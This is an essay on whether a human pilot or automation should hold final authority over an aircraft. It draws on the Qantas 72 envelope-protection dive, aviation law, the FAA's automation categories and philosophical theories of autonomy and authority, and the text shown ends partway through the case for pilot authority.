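# Who should have final authority over an autonomous aircraft: the philosophical and technical grounds

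## Who has the final say over an aircraft today

Final authority over an aircraft is the power to decide what it does when the parties able to control it disagree. International aviation law gives that authority to one person, the pilot in command. Lawmakers wrote that rule when only other people, such as a second pilot, a controller on the ground or airline staff, could disagree with the pilot. Computers now share the controls of many airliners, and some drones fly with nobody steering them from moment to moment. Who should have final authority is partly a moral and legal question about who has the right to decide and who must answer for the result, and partly a technical question about whether a person or a computer perceives more, acts faster and fails less often.

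A Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 is an example of such a disagreement. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send out spikes of false values, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011). Some of these were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air; if it grows too large, the wing stalls. The bad data reached the flight control computers and, as Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* recounts, set off false stall and overspeed warnings. Then the nose pitched down. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, pulled back on the stick, according to a newspaper account quoted in Code7700's *Case Study Qantas 72*. For about two seconds the pull could not counter the dive, according to someone who had read the official report and posted in a thread on the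 pilots' forum PPRuNe (CONF iture and Capn Bloggs, 2011). The dive injured 119 people.

The software responsible was a form of envelope protection, which resists or blocks commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits. It was guarding against a stall that was not happening. Sullivan wanted the nose up, but for those two seconds the computers' command to lower it prevailed, although he legally had the final say for the whole flight.

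### The pilot in command

The legal rule comes from *Rules of the Air* (2024), Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, publishes the text, which dates from 1948. *Rules of the Air* defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator, or the owner in private flying, designates to command the aircraft and conduct the flight safely. That pilot has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The pilot is also responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain who lets the first officer fly or switches on the autopilot remains fully responsible. The pilot may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary. States can file differences between their own law and ICAO's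 standards, but the rules apply without exception over the high seas.

The American version is shorter and has three parts. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3), first makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" as to it. Paragraph (b) allows the pilot to break rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as needed to meet the emergency. Under paragraph (c), a pilot who does so must, on request, send a written report to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

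Airline pilots fly under a parallel rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergencies* lets them set aside company procedures and weather minimums as well as regulations. A related paragraph of the Code requires an airline pilot who declares an emergency to report it within ten days of returning to home base, even if no one requests a report. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares the pilot's position to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail, and describes the emergency power as advance permission to break the rules.

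Both texts give one human the final say, the power to make exceptions and the responsibility for them. Neither requires manufacturers to build controls that always respond to that person's commands. Other rules govern design, so a captain can have final legal authority and still find that pulling on the stick has no effect.

### The airline and the controller

An airline captain also works for an operator. In aviation, the operator is the organisation, or sometimes the individual, with operational control, which is authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, by Blanks, Cook and colleagues, points out that "operator" is not another word for pilot. The white paper comes from AC377, a committee on autonomy in aviation at the standards body ASTM International. An airline exercises most of its operational control in advance, by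 writing procedures, training crews and checking the quality of its aircraft. On the day of the flight, its dispatchers and pilots apply those procedures.

FAA guidance to airlines makes the company responsible for operational control, and makes the captain and the dispatcher (the airline's flight planner on the ground) jointly responsible for the safety of a scheduled flight. During flight, the pilot has more authority. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) then puts the pilot in command of the aircraft and crew, with authority over the other crew members "without limitation". A dispatcher who learns of an emergency in flight must tell the pilot and find out what the pilot has decided. Dispatchers also have their own emergency authority and must report any use of it, but when the two can communicate, the rule leaves the decision to the pilot. Airlines can still put commercial pressure on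 the pilot by radio. The same FAA guidance records a recommendation from US accident investigators that the agency tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

Air traffic control has a different kind of claim to authority. ICAO defines its purpose as preventing collisions and keeping traffic moving in an orderly way. It does this through clearances, which authorise an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions. A pilot on a controlled flight must obtain a clearance and keep to it. If the clearance is unsatisfactory, the pilot may ask for another, which the controller will issue if practicable. The pilot may deviate from a clearance without first getting a new one only in an emergency that needs immediate action, and must then notify the controllers as soon as circumstances permit. The pilot's final authority is therefore not a general right to overrule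 controllers.

The last-second duty to avoid a collision never passes to the controller. Nothing in ICAO's rules relieves the pilot in command of taking whatever action will best avert one, including manoeuvres that on-board collision avoidance equipment advises. In a hijacking, the pilot is to try to land as soon as practicable at a suitable or assigned aerodrome, but even then ICAO makes an exception for "considerations aboard the aircraft", and a note refers the reader back to the pilot's authority.

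The pilot does not have to be on board to have final authority. For small drones, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Remote pilot in command* gives it to a person on the ground in almost the same words. According to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the Way for Safe and Efficient Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, ICAO's first operating standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft became effective in July 2024 and were set to apply from 26 November 2026.

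Part 108, a rule the American FAA proposed in August 2025, would go further. It would cover routine drone flights beyond the sight of anyone on the ground. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, an "operations supervisor" would have final authority over all of an operator's drones, while a "flight coordinator" would have tactical oversight of the aircraft in the air. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. The final rule has been under government review since 10 July 2026, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. If the final rule keeps these roles, final authority will belong to a manager who oversees a whole fleet and does not deal directly with any one aircraft.

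### Authority, responsibility, accountability

Such arrangements are hard to discuss when "in charge" can mean several things. Blanks and colleagues use three definitions from an earlier AC377 report, published in 2022. Authority is the power to give orders or make decisions. Responsibility, which is closely tied to authority, is the duty to complete an assigned task successfully. Accountability is the obligation to answer for a responsible party's actions. The committee did not cover legal liability.

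Blanks and colleagues use the example of an airline that sends an engine to an outside shop for overhaul. The shop decides how to do the work and has the duty to complete it properly, but the airline remains accountable for ensuring that the right maintenance was done, whatever the contract says. They suggest that automation could similarly hold authority and responsibility delegated by people, while accountability stays with a person or an organisation of people. The FAA is warier of such language. It asks designers and operators to treat automation as a tool and to avoid words like "teaming", because describing machines as people can mislead pilots about what a system can do.

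Authority divides further into control and command. Control authority is the power to move the aircraft by setting its control surfaces, path or speed. Command authority is the power to decide how the flight goes, including whether to break a rule in an emergency. Airline crews separate the two every day. When the first officer is the "pilot flying", the captain still has command. Blanks and colleagues expect automation to take over many of the pilot flying's duties, and perhaps one day all of them. They do not think the pilot in command's duties necessarily pass to automation too, least of all the power to break rules in an emergency, and they cite the European regulator's view that "a human is always in command". Who may use that emergency power once software does the flying is a separate dispute.

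The distinction fits the Qantas dive closely. Sullivan was in command throughout, but for about two seconds he lacked effective control of the aircraft's pitch. The distinction also reveals a weakness in the European formula, because a human can be in command of an aircraft without being able to control it.

### The FAA's four categories

How much control a machine has, and whether a pilot can take it back, varies from one function to the next. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) sets out principles and terms to guide later decisions on approving automated aircraft and qualifying their pilots. It covers everything from light aircraft to airliners, drones and air taxis, and uses three questions to sort tasks into four categories. The FAA gives no examples of these categories, so the examples in the last column are the author's.

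| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? | Author's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes | A flight director, which displays the pitch and bank to fly while the pilot does the flying |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | An autopilot holding height and heading |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes | An automatic cabin pressure controller with a manual mode |
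| Autonomous | Yes | No | No | The computer that meters fuel to a modern jet engine |

Unlike supervised automation, alternative automation allows the pilot to stop watching. It need not work in all conditions, because the pilot performs the task in those it cannot handle. Autonomous automation cannot fall back on the pilot, so the FAA requires it to identify and carry out the right behaviour in every possible operating condition, which is far harder to prove than what the other three categories must show.

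The FAA applies these labels to tasks, not to whole aircraft. It considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term to serve as a basis for requirements or a method of approval. One airliner can contain all four categories at once, and each requires different evidence about the equipment and different pilot skills. The FAA notes that even a single task, such as navigating, may need to be divided into smaller parts before anyone can specify what the automation must do and what the pilot must do.

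The FAA acknowledges a drawback to sorting by task. Pilots manage the whole operation, and many automated tasks together can become complex enough to pose a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict their combined behavior early enough to intervene. The agency also still relies on the pilot to handle conditions that neither the designer nor the operator foresaw, but concedes that this becomes difficult or impossible once the pilot's tasks are autonomous.

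The three questions establish who can do a task and who must watch, but they do not directly address whose command prevails when pilot and computer act at the same moment. The Qantas case falls into this gap. Both pilot and computer can pitch an A330 up or down, which sounds like supervised automation, except that a supervising pilot is supposed to be able to step in. The case fits better if, apart from pitching the aircraft, keeping the wing below its stalling angle is treated as a separate task. The protection did that task without supervision, and the captain could not cancel it with the stick. On that reading, an aircraft that nobody would call autonomous contained a small piece of autonomous automation.

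### What machines already decide

Machines have held limited authority over particular functions for decades. Blanks and colleagues list fly-by-wire controls, autopilots and automatic trim as examples. These are mostly simple tasks that need little perception or judgement, and in many cases the pilot flying can revoke the machine's authority in mid-flight. An autopilot, for instance, holds the aircraft's height until the pilot disconnects it, usually with a thumb button, and then flies by hand.

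The engine computer in the table's last row, called full authority digital engine control, is different because the pilot can never meter the fuel by hand, even in an emergency. The computer reads the position of the pilot's thrust lever along with temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds, works out how much fuel the engine should have, and sets the valve. The pilot can ask for more or less thrust and can shut the engine down. The manufacturer and the regulator gave the computer this authority before the aircraft carried any passengers, the manufacturer by choosing the design and the regulator by approving it.

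## Autonomy as self-determination and autonomy as reliable operation

Arguments about autonomous aircraft often shift between two meanings of autonomy. Under the FAA's test, metering an engine's fuel is autonomous because a computer does it unmonitored and no pilot could take over. Autonomy in this sense means working reliably without help. It gives no right to anything, though a good enough record may justify handing over a task. Moral philosophers use the word for people who live by their own judgement, which a fuel controller does not do. This self-determination may give a person a right to decide even when somebody else would decide better.

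### Self-government and unaided work

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". In philosophy, it means the ability to set one's own rules of conduct and follow them, according to the University of Queensland's short guide *Autonomy* (2020). Even a hospital patient deciding about treatment can fall short of this demanding standard through confusion or lack of money. Engineers use a weaker sense, calling a system autonomous if it senses its surroundings and pursues goals without needing a human operator from moment to moment. Its designers and operators choose those goals.

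Immanuel Kant gave the moral sense of autonomy its strictest form in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that his argument starts from the ability to choose actions for reasons. Anyone who chooses this way has to think of herself as free, so nothing outside her will can decide for her. She still needs a law to guide her choice, and it can only be one she imposes on herself. The law's content cannot come from her desires or circumstances, because those just happen to be hers. It must therefore be universal, requiring her to act only on principles that she could consistently will everyone to follow. Kant uses "autonomy" to mean imposing this law on oneself. Since this capacity doesn't depend on anything particular to one person, he concludes that we owe equal respect to everyone who has it.

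Later philosophers write more often about personal autonomy, which covers any part of life, not only moral duty. Their accounts usually require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. For Harry Frankfurt, authenticity depends on second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. A smoker who gives in to a craving she wishes did not move her is not governing herself in that respect. Critics reply that manipulation could also have produced the second-order desire, which would then need checking against a third-order desire, and so on without end. Most theorists want ordinary adults to pass whatever test is used, because autonomy is supposed to protect people from paternalism, which is interference for their own good.

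The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom is the ability to act without obstruction, while autonomy concerns whether the wishes behind the act are one's own. By these definitions, the Qantas captain kept his autonomy throughout the dive but briefly lost the freedom to act on his wishes.

In *Autonomy*, Wheeler tries to place people and machines on one scale. He argues that in machines, governing means controlling, as the governor on a steam engine keeps its speed steady, so a self-governing machine controls itself, or at least the part of its behaviour in question. It need not control every force involved, just as a footballer can score from a free kick by using a wind he cannot change. Autonomy also comes in degrees, which Wheeler measures using three criteria from the philosopher Margaret Boden. These are how far an agent's own experience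 has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent instead of coming from an outside designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent would have to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it as evidence came in.

The stall protection on the Qantas A330 would score close to zero on all of these measures. Engineers wrote its rules, and it could not reconsider them when it received bad data. It was autonomous only in what Wheeler calls a "milder" sense, because people had handed some control to it. A machine can therefore override a pilot with almost no self-government.

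Even the engineering sense of autonomy combines two properties. In *The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. An aircraft that is excellent at avoiding mountains might still wait for a pilot to approve each turn, and one that ignores its pilot might fly badly. The first myth they list is that autonomy is a single quantity, and they argue that any system of people and machines has to balance self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

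On the Qantas flight, the software had more self-directedness than its self-sufficiency justified, since it could block the captain's command but could not recognise false data. Wheeler describes a fatal road accident with roughly the opposite problem. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian about six seconds before hitting her. Its software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that the car should brake hard, but Uber's engineers had left out emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. The changing classifications show that their doubts about the software's perception were reasonable, but it was right about the need to brake and had no means of doing so.

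### How the meanings run together

*Trustworthy Autonomy* is a set of slides by Skoog, an engineer who led work on automatic systems at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center. The slides begin with a dictionary definition of autonomy as "self-directing freedom and especially moral independence", followed by a medical definition about a part of the body that can grow or react independently of the whole organism. Skoog then describes a flying vehicle that answers an emergency call from the wilderness. It plans its own route, files its own flight plan, takes off once someone has loaded the medical supplies, arranges its own refuelling, finds the victim, lands, and connects the victim with medical staff.

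That would be a very capable aircraft, but nothing on the list requires moral independence. The caller and the rescue service set the purpose of the flight. To verify and certify such a complex system, Skoog proposes runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor takes control from more complicated software when a safety limit is near. He draws it as a "deterministic safety net" under an "indeterministic system", one whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict. NASA also wanted to fly part of a mission with no radio link or safety pilot as a backup, and planned to argue for the aircraft's airworthiness on the basis of "human equivalency". By this stage autonomy has become a matter of performance, and the design limits the independence of the most sophisticated software on board. Moral vocabulary remains in places, as in the NASA software component called a "moral compass".

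A dictionary definition on an opening slide does no harm to engineers who know what they are building, but it can confuse an argument about authority. Someone might mix the two senses of autonomy and reason that because an aircraft is autonomous, and autonomous beings are entitled to make their own decisions, pilots should not interfere with it. But the aircraft is autonomous only in the sense that it operates unaided, and the entitlement comes only with self-determination. An opponent can make the same mistake by assuming that an autonomous aircraft must choose its own goals and so cannot be controlled by anyone. The University of Queensland's guide points out that autonomy is always autonomy from someone, so an aircraft that does not follow its pilot's commands may still be doing exactly what its manufacturer and operator arranged for it to do.

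Defenders of human pilots can also confuse self-determination with reliability. They may speak of respecting a pilot's judgement and then cite flights that pilots have saved, which is evidence of reliability. If computers came to save more flights, anyone who relied on that evidence would have to change sides, but someone who believed that pilots have a right to decide would not.

### Whose self-determination is at stake

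A pilot who refuses to take off in a storm governs herself in a full moral sense. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who develops Kant's view, argues that obligations come from "practical identities", the descriptions under which people value themselves and think about what to do. Being a pilot can plausibly be such an identity, and a pilot who treats her profession's standards as her own has a reason to resent a machine that overrules her without good cause.

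Personal autonomy is authority over one's own life, but an airliner may carry several hundred other people. A surgeon's autonomy does not entitle her to choose which operation a patient has, and a captain's final say is likewise better understood as an office she holds for the people the flight can harm. If she is flying alone over empty sea, however, and a computer blocks a risky manoeuvre purely for her sake, its designers are being paternalistic, and she can object on grounds of self-determination. That objection is much weaker when she has passengers, because the block protects them as well.

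The passengers' own claim rests on consent. They choose to board, and from then on they have no say in how the aircraft flies. Philosophers disagree about whether people remain autonomous when they freely put themselves under others' command. On procedural accounts they do, provided that they chose without manipulation. Accounts that require "substantive independence" imply that they do not, but also that many ordinary, voluntary ways of living are non-autonomous. The procedural view fits air travel better, since few people would call airline passengers oppressed. Still, passengers' consent falls short of the informed consent required in medical ethics, because hardly any of them know whether the computers on a given aircraft can block the pilot's commands. Buying a ticket shows at most that they accept some competent arrangement for controlling the flight, not whether they would give final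 authority to a captain or a computer.

People under the flight path have not accepted the risk of a flight even in the way passengers do by buying a ticket. When the aircraft is a drone, they bear nearly all the physical risk and the remote pilot bears none. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) describes a proposal about automated cars that suggests one way to treat them. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin hold that everyone who uses an automated car imposes the same kind of risk on others, and that only luck determines whose cars hurt someone. They would make all users share responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance. A similar scheme for aircraft would pay for injuries, but it would not obtain anyone's permission. People on the ground can decide collectively, through lawmakers and regulators, how much risk to accept. Within that limit, they have good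 reason to want control to rest with whichever person or system is least likely to hit them, and no obvious reason to care which it is.

The machine itself has no claim, and Nyholm's account of agency helps to explain why. He grades agents by what they can do:

- **Basic agency** is pursuing a goal in response to the surroundings. His example is a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
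- **Principled agency** adds rules about how to pursue the goal.
- **Supervised and deferential agency** adds an authority who can stop the agent or take control from it.
- **Responsible agency** requires an agent that can understand criticism, and defend its conduct or change it in response.

Nyholm argues that an automated car has the first three kinds of agency within the limited domain of traffic, but lacks responsible agency because it cannot discuss its reasons for acting or take responsibility for its actions. He compares the car to a small child who rakes leaves while the parent who assigned the task watches. The child may do most of the work, but the parent set the goal and can step in, so Nyholm treats the raking as something they do together. He sees an automated car and its human supervisors as acting together in the same way. The FAA would prefer that designers not describe machines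 as partners.

An autopilot fits this description well. The protection on the A330 fits less well, because for two seconds the captain could not stop it. Nyholm also counts the engineers who monitor a system and update its software as supervisors. By that standard the protection was supervised, but correcting software between flights did not help the people on board. He limits his argument to technology that people can control, update or at least stop, and acknowledges that it may not hold elsewhere. Either way, the software cannot weigh reasons or impose a law on itself, the capacity on which Kantian respect depends. Disconnecting an autopilot therefore does not wrong it, and any case for leaving a computer in control has to rest on what people would gain or lose.

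### Raz's two conditions

Reliability and self-determination both have a place in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Robert Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, thought that nothing could, and claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Raz's answer is the "service conception", on which authority is legitimate when it serves the people subject to it. Gur (2024) contrasts the two positions in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*.

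Raz states the central test, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in a passage quoted in McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011). The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other person "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by treating the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. These reasons exist before the directive. Drivers, for example, have every reason to avoid head-on collisions, but no driver can work out alone which side of the road to use. Once a legislator picks a side, they all do better by keeping to it.

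Raz adds that a binding directive is pre-emptive, meaning that it replaces at least some of the reasons it is based on rather than just being weighed alongside them. A driver who reconsidered at every bend which side of the road to drive on would defeat the purpose of having a rule about it.

For a given class of situations, let *p* be the probability that a pilot acts correctly on her own judgement, and *q* the probability that she does so when she treats an instruction as binding. The instruction passes the test when *q* > *p*. The value of *q* depends both on the accuracy of the equipment and on whether the pilot understands the instruction and carries it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning is correct 98 times in 100 and that crews then perform the manoeuvre properly 95 times in 100. If every other outcome is a failure, *q* is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. A crew that would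 succeed 80 times in 100 unaided should therefore obey the warning, but a crew that would succeed 95 times in 100 should not, even though the warning is correct more often than the crew is.

Each kind of decision also needs its own comparison. A computer that passes the test for avoiding a stall does not thereby gain authority over where to land. So far, this makes legitimate authority depend on reliability, though what counts is how well the person does when following instructions.

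Under Raz's independence condition, authority extends only to matters on which it is "better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself", so no degree of reliability can justify authority over other matters. Choosing whom to marry is plausibly one of these other matters. An expert might pick a more suitable spouse, but most people would rather make a worse choice themselves.

Little of an airline pilot's work is like this. A pilot who stalls an aircraft is no better off for having freely chosen to do so. Harder decisions, such as whether to ditch in the sea or try for a runway beyond a town, involve values as well as technique, but the lives at stake are mostly other people's. The independence condition protects a person's interest in running her own life, so it supports final authority for a solo flyer over empty sea much more strongly than for the captain of a full A330. If a human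 ought to make the captain's choice, there must be another reason, perhaps the need for someone who can be held accountable for it.

### A warning and a blocked stick

Airliners carry equipment that detects other aircraft on a collision course and instructs the crew to climb or descend. If pilots must obey, the instruction closely resembles one of Raz's directives. The crew already have reason to avoid the other aircraft, and the equipment can often track it better than they can. When both aircraft are equipped, the two units exchange signals so that they tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who stops to reconsider may turn a safe manoeuvre into a dangerous one, so the instruction has to replace her own calculation.

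The resemblance is limited because Raz describes authority as a relation between persons, and no one can owe obedience to an electronic device. It makes more sense to place the authority with the regulator or airline that tells pilots to follow the equipment. The equipment then supplies the specific instructions in each situation.

Hard envelope protection, in which a computer blocks the stick, does not tell the pilot to do anything. Raz holds that using power is an exercise of authority only if it includes "an appeal for compliance" by the person subject to it. Hard protection makes no such appeal and needs no compliance. Soft protection comes closer, since the pilot feels the resistance and can give way or push through it. On Raz's account, proving that a hard limit is more reliable than pilots would not give it authority over them. Such proof might still justify installing the limit, but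 the manufacturer and the regulator owe that justification to everyone the aircraft could harm. A pilot could also welcome the limit in advance. Wheeler observes that deliberately giving up control can be rational, and that a sensible agent would want a fast, automatic reaction in sudden danger.

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, objects that Raz's normal justification thesis grants authority to people who lack it. He imagines that he would save better for retirement if he treated a financial expert's instructions as binding. The thesis appears to give her authority over him, yet she can only advise him and has no right to his obedience. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) concludes that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. The objection matters for aircraft because a computer's good record seems to be a reason of this kind.

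Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority and denies that his thesis gives her any. He says she has authority only about what to believe. Once Darwall accepts that a certain fund is best, he knows what to do as well as she does, so he gains nothing more by treating her advice as an order. Raz contrasts this with directives that coordinate people, which themselves change what people have reason to do. McBride infers from Raz's reply that the subject must also be able to know that the authority knows better.

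On this reply, a stall warning is like the financial expert. When a pilot lowers the nose because she believes the warning, she is acting on her own reasons, with better information. A collision instruction is more like the rule of the road, because part of its value comes from the other crew receiving the opposite instruction. The reply therefore saves Raz's account but makes it harder to base a machine's authority on expertise alone, since most of what flight computers are good at would count as advice, however reliable it was.

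Justified obedience need not be unconditional. Quigley, writing about obedience to the state, argues that an automatic habit of obeying that a person can still break is likely to produce better results than a policy of excluding one's own reasons altogether. Such a habit suits a cockpit, where a pilot may have no time to deliberate but warnings are occasionally false. A pilot with this habit could have stopped acting on the Qantas flight's false warnings once she doubted the data. The envelope protection had already pushed the nose down in response to the same data.

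## The case for leaving the final say with a human pilot

On one view, the final say over an aircraft belongs with its pilot, so the Qantas captain should have been able to cancel the dive as soon as he doubted the computers. *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, an August 2025 paper from the European Cockpit Association, defends that view on behalf of European airline pilots. The association calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and the "final arbiter" of decisions that affect safety. It wants designers to build automation that assists pilots' decisions instead of replacing them, and it expects pilots to step in when automatic systems fail or act unpredictably.

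Boeing similarly holds that automation is there to assist the pilot, who remains "the final authority in flight operations", according to *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a 2019 UK government article. The article came out after two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and its author wondered whether the company had followed this philosophy when designing the aircraft.

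NASA researcher Charles Billings developed this view in more detail in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He starts from the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations give the pilot almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility, so Billings concludes that the human operator must be in command. In his view, pilots can command only if they are involved, either flying the aircraft or managing whatever is flying it, and they can be involved only if they are informed. They must be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. Billings wants the automation to monitor the pilot as well, because people fail unpredictably too. He also wants the pilot to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation to have information about the pilot's intentions.

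A button that cancels the computer is not enough to meet these conditions, because a captain who does not know what the computer is doing is not in command in Billings's sense. On the Qantas flight, false stall and overspeed warnings had left the crew badly informed before the computers overrode the captain's stick.

The step from responsibility to authority is less secure. If lawmakers made manufacturers responsible for everything an aircraft did, the same reasoning would give manufacturers the final say. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, notes that present US rules do not allow this. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), she said a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Lawmakers could change those rules, so defenders of the pilot need reasons for wanting a human in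 charge in the first place.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Billings's main reason for leaving the final say with pilots was that designers cannot foresee everything. By 1991, automation could already do nearly all the continuous work of controlling an airliner and most of the separate tasks. Billings argued that airliners still needed pilots because the weather, the aircraft and the automation itself sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty, and use analogies when past experience does not cover a new problem.

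*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) gives several examples. The working group, which advised the FAA, included regulators, airlines, manufacturers, researchers and ALPA, the largest US pilots' union. One example resembles the Qantas dive. In 2005, a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth let the flight computer and autopilot use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's manuals gave the crew no specific instructions for the upset that followed. In another example, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow in 2008. Investigators called the situation unprecedented and credited the crew with keeping the aircraft under control until it hit the ground with its wings level.

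Such cases are rare, so defenders of pilots also cite figures for everyday flying. Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly. The working group's report gives the same figure, which comes from trained observers on 9,155 flights around the world. The observers recorded a malfunction when the crew detected a fault in the engines, flight controls, automation or other systems. They also recorded defects that were known before departure and legal to fly with, if these affected the operation. The 20% could therefore include a flight that took off with one thrust reverser locked out and allowed for a longer landing, as well as a flight that landed after an engine failure.

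In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), the pilots' union ALPA uses the 20% figure to calculate that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each time human error contributed to an accident. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident, and 20% of that is 125,800. Two NASA researchers, Holbrook and Null, cite studies implicating human error in up to 80% of accidents, and dividing 125,800 by 0.8 gives about 157,000.

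This ratio treats every flight with a malfunction as a rescue, although most of those flights were probably never close to crashing. It also counts pilots' mistakes only when an accident followed, but the observers saw many questionable decisions on flights that ended safely. For example, airlines generally tell crews to abandon an unstable approach, such as one that is too fast or too high, and try again. According to the working group, crews abandoned only 3% of the unstable approaches that observers recorded. The other 97% ended in safe landings, which could reflect good judgement or good luck, and ALPA's ratio omits these decisions in either case.

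A second pair of figures is more relevant to the argument. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, considers major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. The paper attributes both figures to the 2013 report.

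The working group reviewed only 20 major incidents, meaning events that a formal board investigated but that did not qualify as accidents, so 55 per cent is 11 incidents. The cases without a procedure then number about five, or nine or ten if the percentage for those cases refers to all 20 incidents. The group describes only some of the 20 as cases in which pilots prevented an accident. It also notes that many of the investigations began because something had failed unexpectedly, so a high share of unexpected failures is unsurprising. The incidents are evidence that crews sometimes cope without any procedure, but not of how often they do.

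The same group reviewed 26 accidents, and these look much worse for pilots. Manual handling errors played a part in over 60% of them, and malfunctions in only 15%. Aerospace America instead reports that just over half of accidents involve a technical failure that the pilots could not resolve. In the 2013 report, malfunctions played a part in more than half of major incidents, not accidents.

Even the handling errors do not settle who should have the final say, because in many of them the pilot was not overruling a computer. Some crews, for example, failed to take proper control after the autopilot had disconnected, when only they could fly the aircraft.

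A fair test would look only at cases where the pilot and the computer disagree. Let *f* be the share of flights on which the computer would make a fatal mistake, *r* the share of those mistakes that a pilot with the final say would catch, and *h* the share of flights on which the pilot would fatally overrule a computer that was right. Leaving the final say with the pilot saves more flights than it loses when *f* × *r* is greater than *h*. The rescue figures give some indication of *f* × *r*, and the accident figures give some indication of *h*, but neither set measures these quantities directly. As computers improve, *f* falls, and the pilot's power to overrule them becomes harder to justify unless *h* falls as well. The product *f* × *r* will stay large only if computers keep making mistakes that their designers did not foresee and that pilots can recognise in time.

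We have some reason to expect such mistakes. A pilot's error usually endangers one flight, whereas an airline can load a single software error into its entire fleet at once, according to the UK government article. A pilot on each aircraft provides a check that does not share the software's faults. NASA researchers who tested several crew arrangements, including a pilot flying alone, concluded in 2017 that the crew's adaptability was "instrumental in overcoming non-normal conditions", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. That supports keeping adaptable people on board, but it leaves open whether they should prevail in every disagreement. Neogi and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have little data on how people keep flights safe.

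### What an expert pilot knows

Another argument is that a pilot's expertise cannot be written down as a set of rules. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus defended this view of expert skill for decades. In 1980 he and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning in a study for the US Air Force. A beginner follows explicit instructions, such as lowering the nose at a given speed. An expert has met so many situations that she sees what a new one calls for and responds without consulting a rule. Dreyfus thought this ability depends on having a body and on long practice in the world, and that a computer working from its designers' description of the world would lack it.

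The A330's stall protection illustrates his worry, because its designers had reduced the danger to a measured angle. A pilot can check a suspicious reading against the view outside, the sound of the air and the feel of the aircraft. The second part of the argument is that automation weakens this skill. Displays and automatic modes show pilots what the designers thought mattered, and pilots spend less time handling the aircraft themselves. Those who accept the argument therefore want cockpits that give pilots direct, practised control, so that the person responsible for the flight also has the skill to fly it.

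Dreyfus aimed his criticism at programs that followed written rules. In 1991 Billings could write that computers learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood areas, but neural networks now learn from examples across very broad ones, and nobody has to list the features that matter for them. Dreyfus knew of such networks and replied that they would generalise as people do only if they shared human needs and something like a human body. But an aircraft's computer has to keep the aircraft safe, not generalise as people do, and autopilots already hold altitude more precisely than pilots without any feel for flying.

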